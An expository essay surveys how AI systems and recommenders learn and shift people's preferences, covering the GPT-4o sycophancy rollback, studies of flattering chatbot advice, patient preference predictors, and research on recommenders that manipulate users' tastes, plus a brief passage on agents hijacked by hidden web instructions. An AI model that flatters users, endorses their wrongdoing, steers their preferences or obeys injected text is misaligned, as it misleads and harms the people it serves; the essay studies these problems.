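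OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, because training can lag behind the text, teach the wrong lesson or fail to cover unusual situations. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of test scenarios to measure this gap (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI interprets the results as broad improvement over time, though older models lose some marks for breaking rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

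### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to such documents, cites the GPT-4o update as an example of a model that broke its developer's rules. OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

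OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, OpenAI later attributed the problem to a combination of changes. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence that this happens broadly.

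A useful signal can do this. In an invented example, each answer's total is a weighted sum of the main signal and the clicks.

| | Main signal | Clicks | Total, clicks weighted 20% | Total, clicks weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The order reverses once clicks have more than 37.5% of the weight, even though neither signal has become less accurate. The weight on a click, like the weight on replies in X's feed, is a judgment about what the click is worth.

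The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, and they liked it. A test that measures approval can't reveal that a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' reactions. It has since added such tests and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

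OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That's true, but personalisation may not fix sycophancy, because a chatbot that adapts to what each person approves of could flatter them more effectively.

### What flattering advice does to people

Withdrawing one update didn't end the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested 11 models from several companies. It measured how often their answers explicitly endorsed what the user had done, excluding answers that took no side.

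On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 47% higher. (The wording doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase, to about 57%, or one of 47 percentage points, to 86%.) Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. When users described actions such as deceiving someone or behaving irresponsibly, the models endorsed 47% of them.

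Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit voters and American advice columnists aren't the final authority on right and wrong. But a model that clears half of the people a community has judged to be at fault is a poor source of a second opinion.

Two preregistered experiments then tested how flattery affects users. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering answer or one that matched the human consensus. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. The table shows the difference flattery made on scales from 1 to 7.

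| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. People's personality, background and attitude to AI made little difference to the size of the effects. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain why its users were less inclined to apologise.

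Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that made its users worse at settling their quarrels.

Every participant in the experiments received advice, so the figures compare two kinds of adviser and don't measure the harm of flattery alone. Some of the difference may come from the other chatbot talking people out of a position they would otherwise have kept. Nobody could check who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and a person who had been blamed unfairly might be correct to feel more confident. Participants also reported their intentions just after the conversation, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually apologized.

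### An adviser that shares your reasons

Agreeing with someone's decision is different from agreeing with her reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In the study, 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a 21-item questionnaire on the Schwartz values, a set of basic values arranged in a circle that some feeds use for ranking. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas, each between two opposing values.

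One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. If a participant's questionnaire answers showed that she valued caring above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as her favoured decision. Three chatbots advised her, and she chose the one she would want to ask about a similar decision. The last column gives each chatbot's share of choices across all eight dilemmas.

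| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on both | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Agrees on the decision | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Agrees on the reasons | Stay at home | Caring for Maya means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The researchers began with 200 published dilemmas and kept only those that two language models independently matched to the same pair of opposing values. Forty-two people who didn't know the intended labels then checked that readers could recognise each reply's recommendation and reason.

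The adviser that shared only the reasons led the one that agreed fully by 8.3 percentage points and the one that agreed only on the decision by 10.1 points, and neither lead is likely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative grounded in what they care about. If so, an adviser could disagree with people and still be popular, which would be good news after the experiments on flattery.

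A simpler explanation, though, is that participants may have ignored the reasons and picked whichever adviser recommended the option they liked. Two advisers recommended going to the party, so they would have split its supporters, while the third would have attracted everyone who preferred the other option. If the questionnaire identified people's favoured option 60% of the time, the shares would be 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly what the study found. The logit rule has a similar problem with near-duplicates, as the second thriller showed.

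The study can't rule this out, because it inferred the decision each person favoured from a value score instead of asking. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not match what people would decide. The simpler explanation also fits the small difference between two advisers that made the same recommendation. The one that shared the person's reasons led by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had written a fourth kind of reply, which recommended the other option for the other value's reasons, but didn't show it to participants. Including that reply and asking people what they would do themselves would probably settle the matter. If the simpler explanation is right, this study supports Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that people like advisers who agree with them.

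In the last part, participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would recommend. They could also refuse every adviser.

| Role | Chose no adviser |
|---|---|
| Consult it about a task | 12% |
| Let it draft a message for review | 27% |
| Let it act for them | 38% |

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both roles used the same six tasks, such as responding to an apology, choosing a charity and screening job candidates, whereas drafting used different tasks. People refused to let an adviser act about as often for personal matters (37%) as for decisions that affected others (40%). People who held one value much more strongly than its opposite were more likely to refuse a consultation or a draft, although this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

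Among people who did choose an adviser, the preference for shared reasons weakened. The balance between the adviser that shared only their reasons and the one that shared both their reasons and their decisions shifted 12.9 points towards the second, so neither had a reliable lead. Park and colleagues think people may care more about an adviser's decisions once it can act on them. But participants had also stopped seeing actual recommendations, which would be enough to remove the lead under the simpler explanation.

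All the choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't question or correct an adviser. Their values also leaned towards concern for others, and the preference for shared reasons was stronger in dilemmas about those values. The firmest result is that participants refused to let an adviser act for them merely because it was built to match their values on both counts.

### When the person cannot be asked

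An unconscious patient can't give permission for treatment, so if she left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that people predicted a patient's choice in hypothetical cases correctly only 68% of the time. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make them more accurate.

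In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of people with similar characteristics. Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on any earlier treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what she would probably want.

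One argument for predicting a patient's wishes from her own words is that a relative's guess is also a prediction, and it can be coloured by grief, guilt or the relative's own wishes. Many relatives find the decision distressing, and good evidence about the patient's views might relieve them. Using her own words also answers a complaint about statistical prediction, which would treat her as a typical member of her age group or religion, because it draws on evidence about her in particular.

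However, few people discuss ventilators in their emails, so a model would have to infer a medical choice from remarks about other things. The party dilemma shows how uncertain that inference is, since caring for Maya could support either option. People's views may also change when they become ill. Someone who wrote at 40 that she would hate to live with a disability might feel differently at 70, when she has one.

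A deeper objection is that respecting a patient's autonomy means more than choosing the option she would have picked. A daughter who thinks through what her mother cared about is engaging with her mother's reasons, while a model might produce the same answer from a pattern in the mother's vocabulary. This objection has some force, mainly as an argument about who should decide. A patient who would have refused a treatment presumably wants others to refuse it for her, and may not much mind how they reached that decision.

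High accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would want a treatment and 30 would refuse it. A rule that always recommends treatment is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than relatives are, but it is wrong about every patient who would refuse. Hospitals would need to know how often a predictor wrongly recommends treatment and how often it wrongly recommends against it, because wrongly ending treatment is usually irreversible.

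Some evidence supports the simpler kind of predictor. In a preliminary 2007 analysis, Shalowitz and colleagues found that a rule based on public surveys predicted patients' choices about as well as relatives did. The 2024 proposal for a personal version argued that it was feasible but reported no trial. Researchers could test it on people who can still state their choices, by hiding those choices from the model and a relative and comparing how well each predicts them. Even a perfect model would make some mistakes if patients wavered on close calls, as participants in the kidney studies did.

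Park and colleagues studied people who could do each task themselves, so the reluctance they found may not extend to unconscious patients. It does suggest asking people in advance whether they would want a predictor used. Someone who agreed while healthy could read its answers and correct the wrong ones, which would give her relatives something closer to written instructions than to a guess. Without her consent, it is safer to treat the predictor's answers as one piece of evidence for the people who knew her.

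### Are preferences and text too thin?

A system that can predict what a patient would choose, but not why, can't help much in a situation nobody foresaw. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness in how AI systems represent values. The title refers to the aim of aligning AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them, so that, for example, a company doesn't turn its users' wish for connection into a target for daily active users.

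They argue that a preference ordering records what someone chose but not why. If the employee takes the promotion, the record is the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her father. Economists have tried to fix this by counting only informed or unbiased preferences. But someone then has to decide what counts as "informed", and that can't be determined from the preferences themselves.

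Written principles express reasons more easily, but Edelman and colleagues think they leave too much open to interpretation. For example, developers might instruct a chatbot to be helpful, and a student might then ask it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the concepts would be a compromise. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which is right, so the model may interpret it differently next time. Developers who add "but be safe" after an accident can't foresee how the new phrase will interact with the old one. Written principles can also contain slogans such as "family values", which may express a considered value or just loyalty to a political side.

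They want thick models of value, which would limit what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. A model might count only what people consider part of living well, which would exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth. It might also require that a value be linked to a real practice or situation, or that a new value improve on an old one, for example by accounting for something the old one overlooked.

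The paper's main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's core contributors, developed with others. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant might begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, the participant may settle on whether the girl has a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. The method records this as the participant's value instead of the slogan.

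Participants then judge whether a person in that situation would become wiser by moving from one value to another. Each judgment becomes an arrow between two values, and an algorithm uses the arrows to find the values that participants favoured most. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

This result is encouraging on such a divisive question. But it measures whether people accept the procedure, which ends before anyone uses the winning values to write or choose a chatbot's answers. It therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would give the girl better advice. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

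Their criticism of text is also somewhat unfair to the documents that laboratories now publish. They list OpenAI's *Model Spec* as an example of values held as loose text, but exempt the law because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. The *Model Spec* has levels of authority, lists of considerations for borderline cases, and examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI compares the document's role to that of a constitution and case law combined. However, most of this structure determines which instructions take priority. It does little to explain why honesty matters or what should happen when honesty and kindness conflict, which a thick model would explain.

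A grammar of values isn't neutral either, because a rule that excludes slogans and things valued only as a means to something else will sometimes exclude what a person sincerely cares about. The interviewer's questions may also lead her towards answers the method accepts. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar worry that users of ordinary chatbots may accept values the chatbot has suggested.

### Agents that choose what a person sees

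Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that a chatbot that can discuss someone's values should also choose her news and entertainment. Today's recommenders depend on records of behaviour, so platforms have a reason to watch everyone closely and to grow as large as possible, and users can correct a feed only by changing what they click. A language model can instead read the posts themselves and ask the user what she wants.

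Their proposed system has four parts:

- a description of the user's preferences and of relevant social values, which she can read and edit
- a record of what she has seen recently, so that the system can notice repetition
- a way to find candidate items, either on one platform or across the web
- a model that compares the candidates with the other information and ranks them

The value sliders for X already use a language model to score posts inside an ordinary feed. A more ambitious system would have an agent find and select the content itself. A researcher who visits X only because people announce new papers there could have an agent search archives, mailing lists and forums and return a single digest. If she asked, the agent could explain why it included a paper, and she could change the description that led to the choice. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls such agents "Attention Guardians"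 and stresses that they could learn people's values by talking with them.

Lazar and colleagues respond to several objections. Language models cost more to run than ordinary recommenders, but costs are falling quickly. The models may not represent a person's values reliably over time, though one study found that profiles written in plain language predicted preferences about as well as matrix factorisation. People might use an agent to avoid opposing views, but most don't choose to do so now, and they could ask for variety. Lazar and colleagues admit they have no easy answer to the effort of explaining oneself to an agent, because many users would rather scroll.

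Some of the benefits depend on how developers build the agents. *iAgent* (2025), which proposes an agent as a shield between users and recommenders, notes that existing recommendation agents commonly use a person's past interactions as their memory. Such an agent would have the same trouble as earlier recommenders in distinguishing what people like from what they do out of habit, even if it described their preferences fluently. If its developer also trained it on users' approval, it might learn to confirm their tastes as readily as chatbots tell users they were right in a quarrel.

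An agent that reads the open web can also encounter text written to hijack it, such as a hidden instruction to promote a product. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives web pages and other quoted material no authority by default, but Lazar and colleagues point out that no current system is immune. They consider the danger serious, though not clearly worse than that of today's feeds. That comparison seems to understate the danger when an agent holds a detailed profile of someone's values and can act in her name, because an attacker who takes control of the agent gains both the profile and the ability to act as her.

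So far this is mainly an argument for building such systems, and Lazar and colleagues agree that only working prototypes can test it. Who owns the system may matter as much as its design. A small model that runs on the user's own device could serve only her, but an agent run by a large technology company might leave her with one gatekeeper instead of several.

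## How advice changes the people it models

Most of the methods described so far treat a person's values as fixed, so the system only has to observe them accurately. Matrix factorisation fits one vector to a whole viewing history, and a value slider stays where the user left it. But advice affects what people see and may affect what they want, so the system's next round of data partly reflects its earlier advice.

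### A feedback loop on a video platform

A recommender selects what to show users, and their responses become training data that shapes its later selections. It gets no responses to videos it never shows, so a wrong prediction that someone dislikes cookery can last for years.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, traced this loop in a field experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform stopped boosting the videos.

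The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Ordinary clicks couldn't correct this because these users rarely saw any celebrities to click on. The campaign gave them the chance, and the next update showed them more celebrity content. If the researchers are right, the system discovered a taste these users already had and didn't change it.

The evidence for this includes shifts in the mix of videos after the campaign and differences between users who had previously seen a lot of such content and those who had seen little. This is good evidence that the algorithm changed, but some users may also have come to like celebrity videos by watching them. Luo and colleagues also call the outcome a better match between content and users, but in doing so they assume that people who watched more at 3 a.m. were getting what they wanted. A designer who adds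 break reminders to a feed, as the two-self model suggests, should check what the system learns from those reminders.

### Preferences that depend on what the system does

To represent a real change in taste, the utility function needs a second input:

utility = u(programme, θ)

next θ = f(θ, programme shown)

Here θ is the person's state of mind, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. In the first line, the same programme can have different utilities for her at different times. In the second, her next state depends partly on what the system shows her. A preference shift is the difference between how her tastes develop with the system and how they would have developed without it.

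Suppose a system picks true crime or comedy for a viewer on each of two evenings. At first she values true crime at 5 and comedy at 1. One evening of true crime leaves her permanently anxious, and from then on she values true crime at −4 and comedy at 2. The table shows the total value of the two evenings according to her initial tastes, her tastes as each programme begins, and her final tastes.

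| First evening, second evening | Initial tastes | Current tastes | Final tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crime, true crime | 10 | 1 | −8 |
| True crime, comedy | 6 | 7 | −2 |
| Comedy, true crime | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Comedy, comedy | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each standard leads to a different schedule. Her initial tastes favour two evenings of true crime, although she would hate the second. Her current tastes favour true crime followed by comedy. Her final tastes favour comedy twice, although that schedule would leave her still wanting true crime. The system has complete information about her in this example, so more data wouldn't settle which schedule is best.

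*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases in general. In one example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. Scoring each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time gives −100 for the first and +100 for each later one. Over three or more steps, the best policy by this standard is therefore to convert him. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement implicitly use the same standard, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

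Most people would call Bob's conversion manipulation, but that judgment doesn't follow from the numbers. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one about a child who hates the piano at first and comes to love it.

### Eight standards and their difficulties

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a designer might choose.

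| Standard | How it judges the system's actions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so successful persuasion counts in the system's favour |
| Initial preferences | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
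| Natural preferences | By the preferences the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward bad influence |
| Current preferences without influence | By current preferences, if the person changes exactly as they would have anyway | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Immediate reaction | By the next response only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can achieve |
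| Privileged preferences | By one set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and satisfying it may change the person anyway |
| Unanimous improvement | By whether every set of preferences the person could have rates the result at least as highly as having no system | Often permits only inaction |

The last standard is the most cautious. Suppose the viewer would watch comedy on both evenings without a recommender. That is worth 2 by her original tastes and 4 by her changed tastes. Every schedule that includes true crime has a negative total by her changed tastes, so the system has to leave her with comedy.

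Sycophancy in chatbots fits the standard of final preferences, because raters judge answers only after those answers have had a chance to influence them.

Designers can prevent some kinds of influence by making the system plan only a short way ahead, but this can also encourage clickbait. A short-sighted system can't learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and it has no reason to use those whose benefits come late. If a shift in someone's tastes lowers engagement by 3 points once and then raises it by 0.1 points every evening, the gains take 30 evenings to make up for the loss, so a system that plans a week ahead has no reason to cause the shift. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. This is partly why YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

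These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because parents and teachers, without a theory that settles every case, still help people whose preferences are changing.

### Estimating a shift before release

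An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), offers a practical way to apply two of these standards. The researchers train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model estimates how those people's preferences changed, and the researchers then use it to simulate how a new recommender would change them.

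They then compare the simulated preferences with two sets that they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if she saw random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The new recommender earns points for choices that also score well under these two sets, so it earns less if its choices score well only because it changed the user's preferences.

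The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever was convenient. The table shows average total engagement for a recommender that planned ahead.

| Engagement judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

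Without the penalty, users engaged a lot with items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty removed this effect but reduced engagement, as a platform would normally measure it, by about 30%.

Those figures come from a test in which the system was given an exact model of how the users changed. When it had to learn this model from data, the penalised recommender still did better, but the learned model overestimated the other recommender, putting the sum of its three scores at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such an estimate might approve a recommender that was much worse than the estimate suggested.

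Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the system would be rewarded for manipulating users, which may not be true on every platform. The method also needs an assumption about how people choose, which brings its own difficulties. Random recommendations are also a doubtful baseline, since a month of random videos would presumably change people too.

### A ranking that learns from its readers

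*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real readers. The researchers first asked 432 Americans to choose from randomly ordered lists of ten news articles. Each list covered a single event and had two articles from each of five political positions, from strongly left to strongly right.

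People were about 9% more likely to click an article than the one just below it, so they were about 2.2 times as likely to click the first article as the tenth. They also preferred articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of the people with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

In the main experiment, 1,534 participants used lists that changed as people clicked. Half of the lists were the same for everyone, and a click added one point to an article's popularity. The other half were personalised, with separate rankings for left, centre and right, and a like or share added another 100 points. At these rates, a click by someone with a 50% chance of liking the article adds 51 points on average, and a click by someone with a 35% chance adds 36. People with strong views therefore had more influence over what others on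 their side saw.

The team ran three lists of each type on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each of the 24 lists received about 250 visits. With the personalised lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist articles. Centrist participants' clicks didn't change significantly. For right-leaning readers, strongly right-wing articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

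The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it can't separate their effects. In the team's simulations, personalisation mattered more. Counting a like as 100 clicks is also an extreme setting. Three lists per topic and type are too few for a statistical test that compares whole lists, but the pattern still held when the researchers grouped neighbouring clicks to account for earlier visitors influencing later ones.

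Participants saw only one list on each topic, so they had little time to develop new tastes. Their clicks changed because earlier visitors had changed the order of the articles. D'Ignazi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a change in consumption and say they didn't assess lasting changes in opinion.

### From clicks to opinions

The best evidence on opinions comes from an experiment on the social media platform X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

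Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views, according to Nature Asia. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, according to a statement from the University of St.Gallen. Their chronological feeds therefore still showed those activists' posts. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, but they may have started too late to detect an influence that had already happened.

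The X experiment measured attitudes as well as clicks, but an attitude to a current issue isn't the same as a value. Someone who starts to rank crime above healthcare may have read more about crime without caring any less about sick people. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found small changes in warmth towards the parties. These experiments measured changes in exposure, clicks and some opinions, but they don't show that a feed changed anyone's basic values.

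### Users who steer the algorithm

Many users know that a feed learns from their behaviour, and some change how they behave to influence what it shows them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali models this as a game in which the algorithm optimises for long sessions. As in the two-self model, the user's System 2 decides whether to engage and System 1 determines for how long.

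One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer when the singer is on, so the platform prefers to play the singer. If the algorithm also expects most listeners to want the singer, she can correct it only by refusing songs she would have enjoyed. That is worth doing only if she plans far enough ahead:

planning horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

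The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is how much she cares about the next recommendation relative to the current one. If calm music is worth 5 to her and the singer 4, her horizon must be longer than 5, which means a γ above 0.8. If the singer is worth 4.5, her horizon must be longer than 10. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts whatever is recommended, and the algorithm keeps playing the singer. Steering is therefore hardest when the two options are nearly equal in value, though the listener then also loses less by accepting the singer.

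Now suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs her a little effort. The critical horizon becomes

(value of calm music − r × value of the singer + cost of pressing) / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

where r is the length of a calm session divided by the length of a session with the singer. If r is 0.5 and pressing costs 0.5, the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to communicate only by refusing. She can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time.

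The model assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm's picture of her strategy is perfectly accurate. A real platform might also ignore the button. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's "not interested" option soon stops working.

Steering also makes behavioural data harder to interpret. The listener refuses songs she likes, so a system that treats each refusal as dislike will underestimate how much she enjoys the singer. Revealed preference can thus fail when a user thinks ahead, as well as when she acts on impulse.

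### Protest through false ratings

People also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some campaigns ask supporters to engage with authors they believe an algorithm is suppressing.

The paper explains why this can work. Recommenders reduce computation by keeping only the strongest patterns in a table of ratings, and a small group with unusual tastes may produce a pattern too weak to be kept. Suppose 100 readers rate a thriller 5, four others rate a poetry collection 5, and every other rating is 0. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the rating times the square root of the group's size, so the thriller's is 50 and the poetry collection's is 10. A system that keeps only patterns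 stronger than 15 will recommend the thriller to everyone.

If 20 of the thriller readers pretend to like the poetry and rate it 4, the strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 18.6. The system then keeps both patterns and recommends poetry to the four people who want it. Those 20 readers still get the thriller, because they rated it higher.

The protest also benefits a platform that measures success by engagement. Fedorova and colleagues define such a platform's utility as the sum of all ratings, which rises here from 520 to 600. The increase follows almost directly from this definition, which leaves out any harm to the platform from misleading data. But it shows that rising engagement can be a sign of protest, and a company that saw only the total would have no reason to suspect a problem.

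A simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books, suggests that the strategy doesn't depend on such tidy groups. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy barely changed. Real campaigns would struggle to recruit so many people.

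### When is an influenced preference one's own?

A preference can still be someone's own when another person has influenced it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives the example of a frustrated lawyer who realises she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Brown thinks authenticity has several dimensions and concentrates on volitional alignment (acting on desires that one endorses on reflection) and self-understanding.

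Brown argues that recommenders tend to undermine volitional alignment because they learn from behaviour that people may not endorse. He cites an experiment in which participants could set hard-to-override limits on their screen time. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

But recommenders can also help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. This is a problem for designers who want to give users more control, because House would probably never have asked for that playlist. Brown suggests that a system could tell users which groups they resemble and ask whether they want more of the same. Some users would find that helpful, but the question could expose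 someone whose family shares the screen.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself from an algorithm, because it reasons from what similar people do, and what a person believes and wants is for her to decide. In Doyle's view, someone who announces that he is angry because his wristband detected anger in his voice has given up responsibility for making up his own mind.

Brown replies that House didn't defer to Netflix. She treated its suggestions as a reason to ask a question and then answered it herself, and Doyle limits his argument to people who accept an algorithm's verdict without reflection. The reply works for House, but reflection protects people less if a system has already influenced the desires and beliefs they reflect with. Once Bob believes in conspiracies, he wants to see more of them and may well endorse that desire, so he could pass the test of volitional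 alignment.

Brown's other condition, self-understanding, offers some protection if the system explains its choices to users. In one of his examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. She starts to avoid her conservative relatives, but the system is responding mainly to her neighbourhood. An accurate explanation would remove her reason for avoiding them. It might not protect Bob, who could learn exactly how the feed converted him and be grateful for the change.
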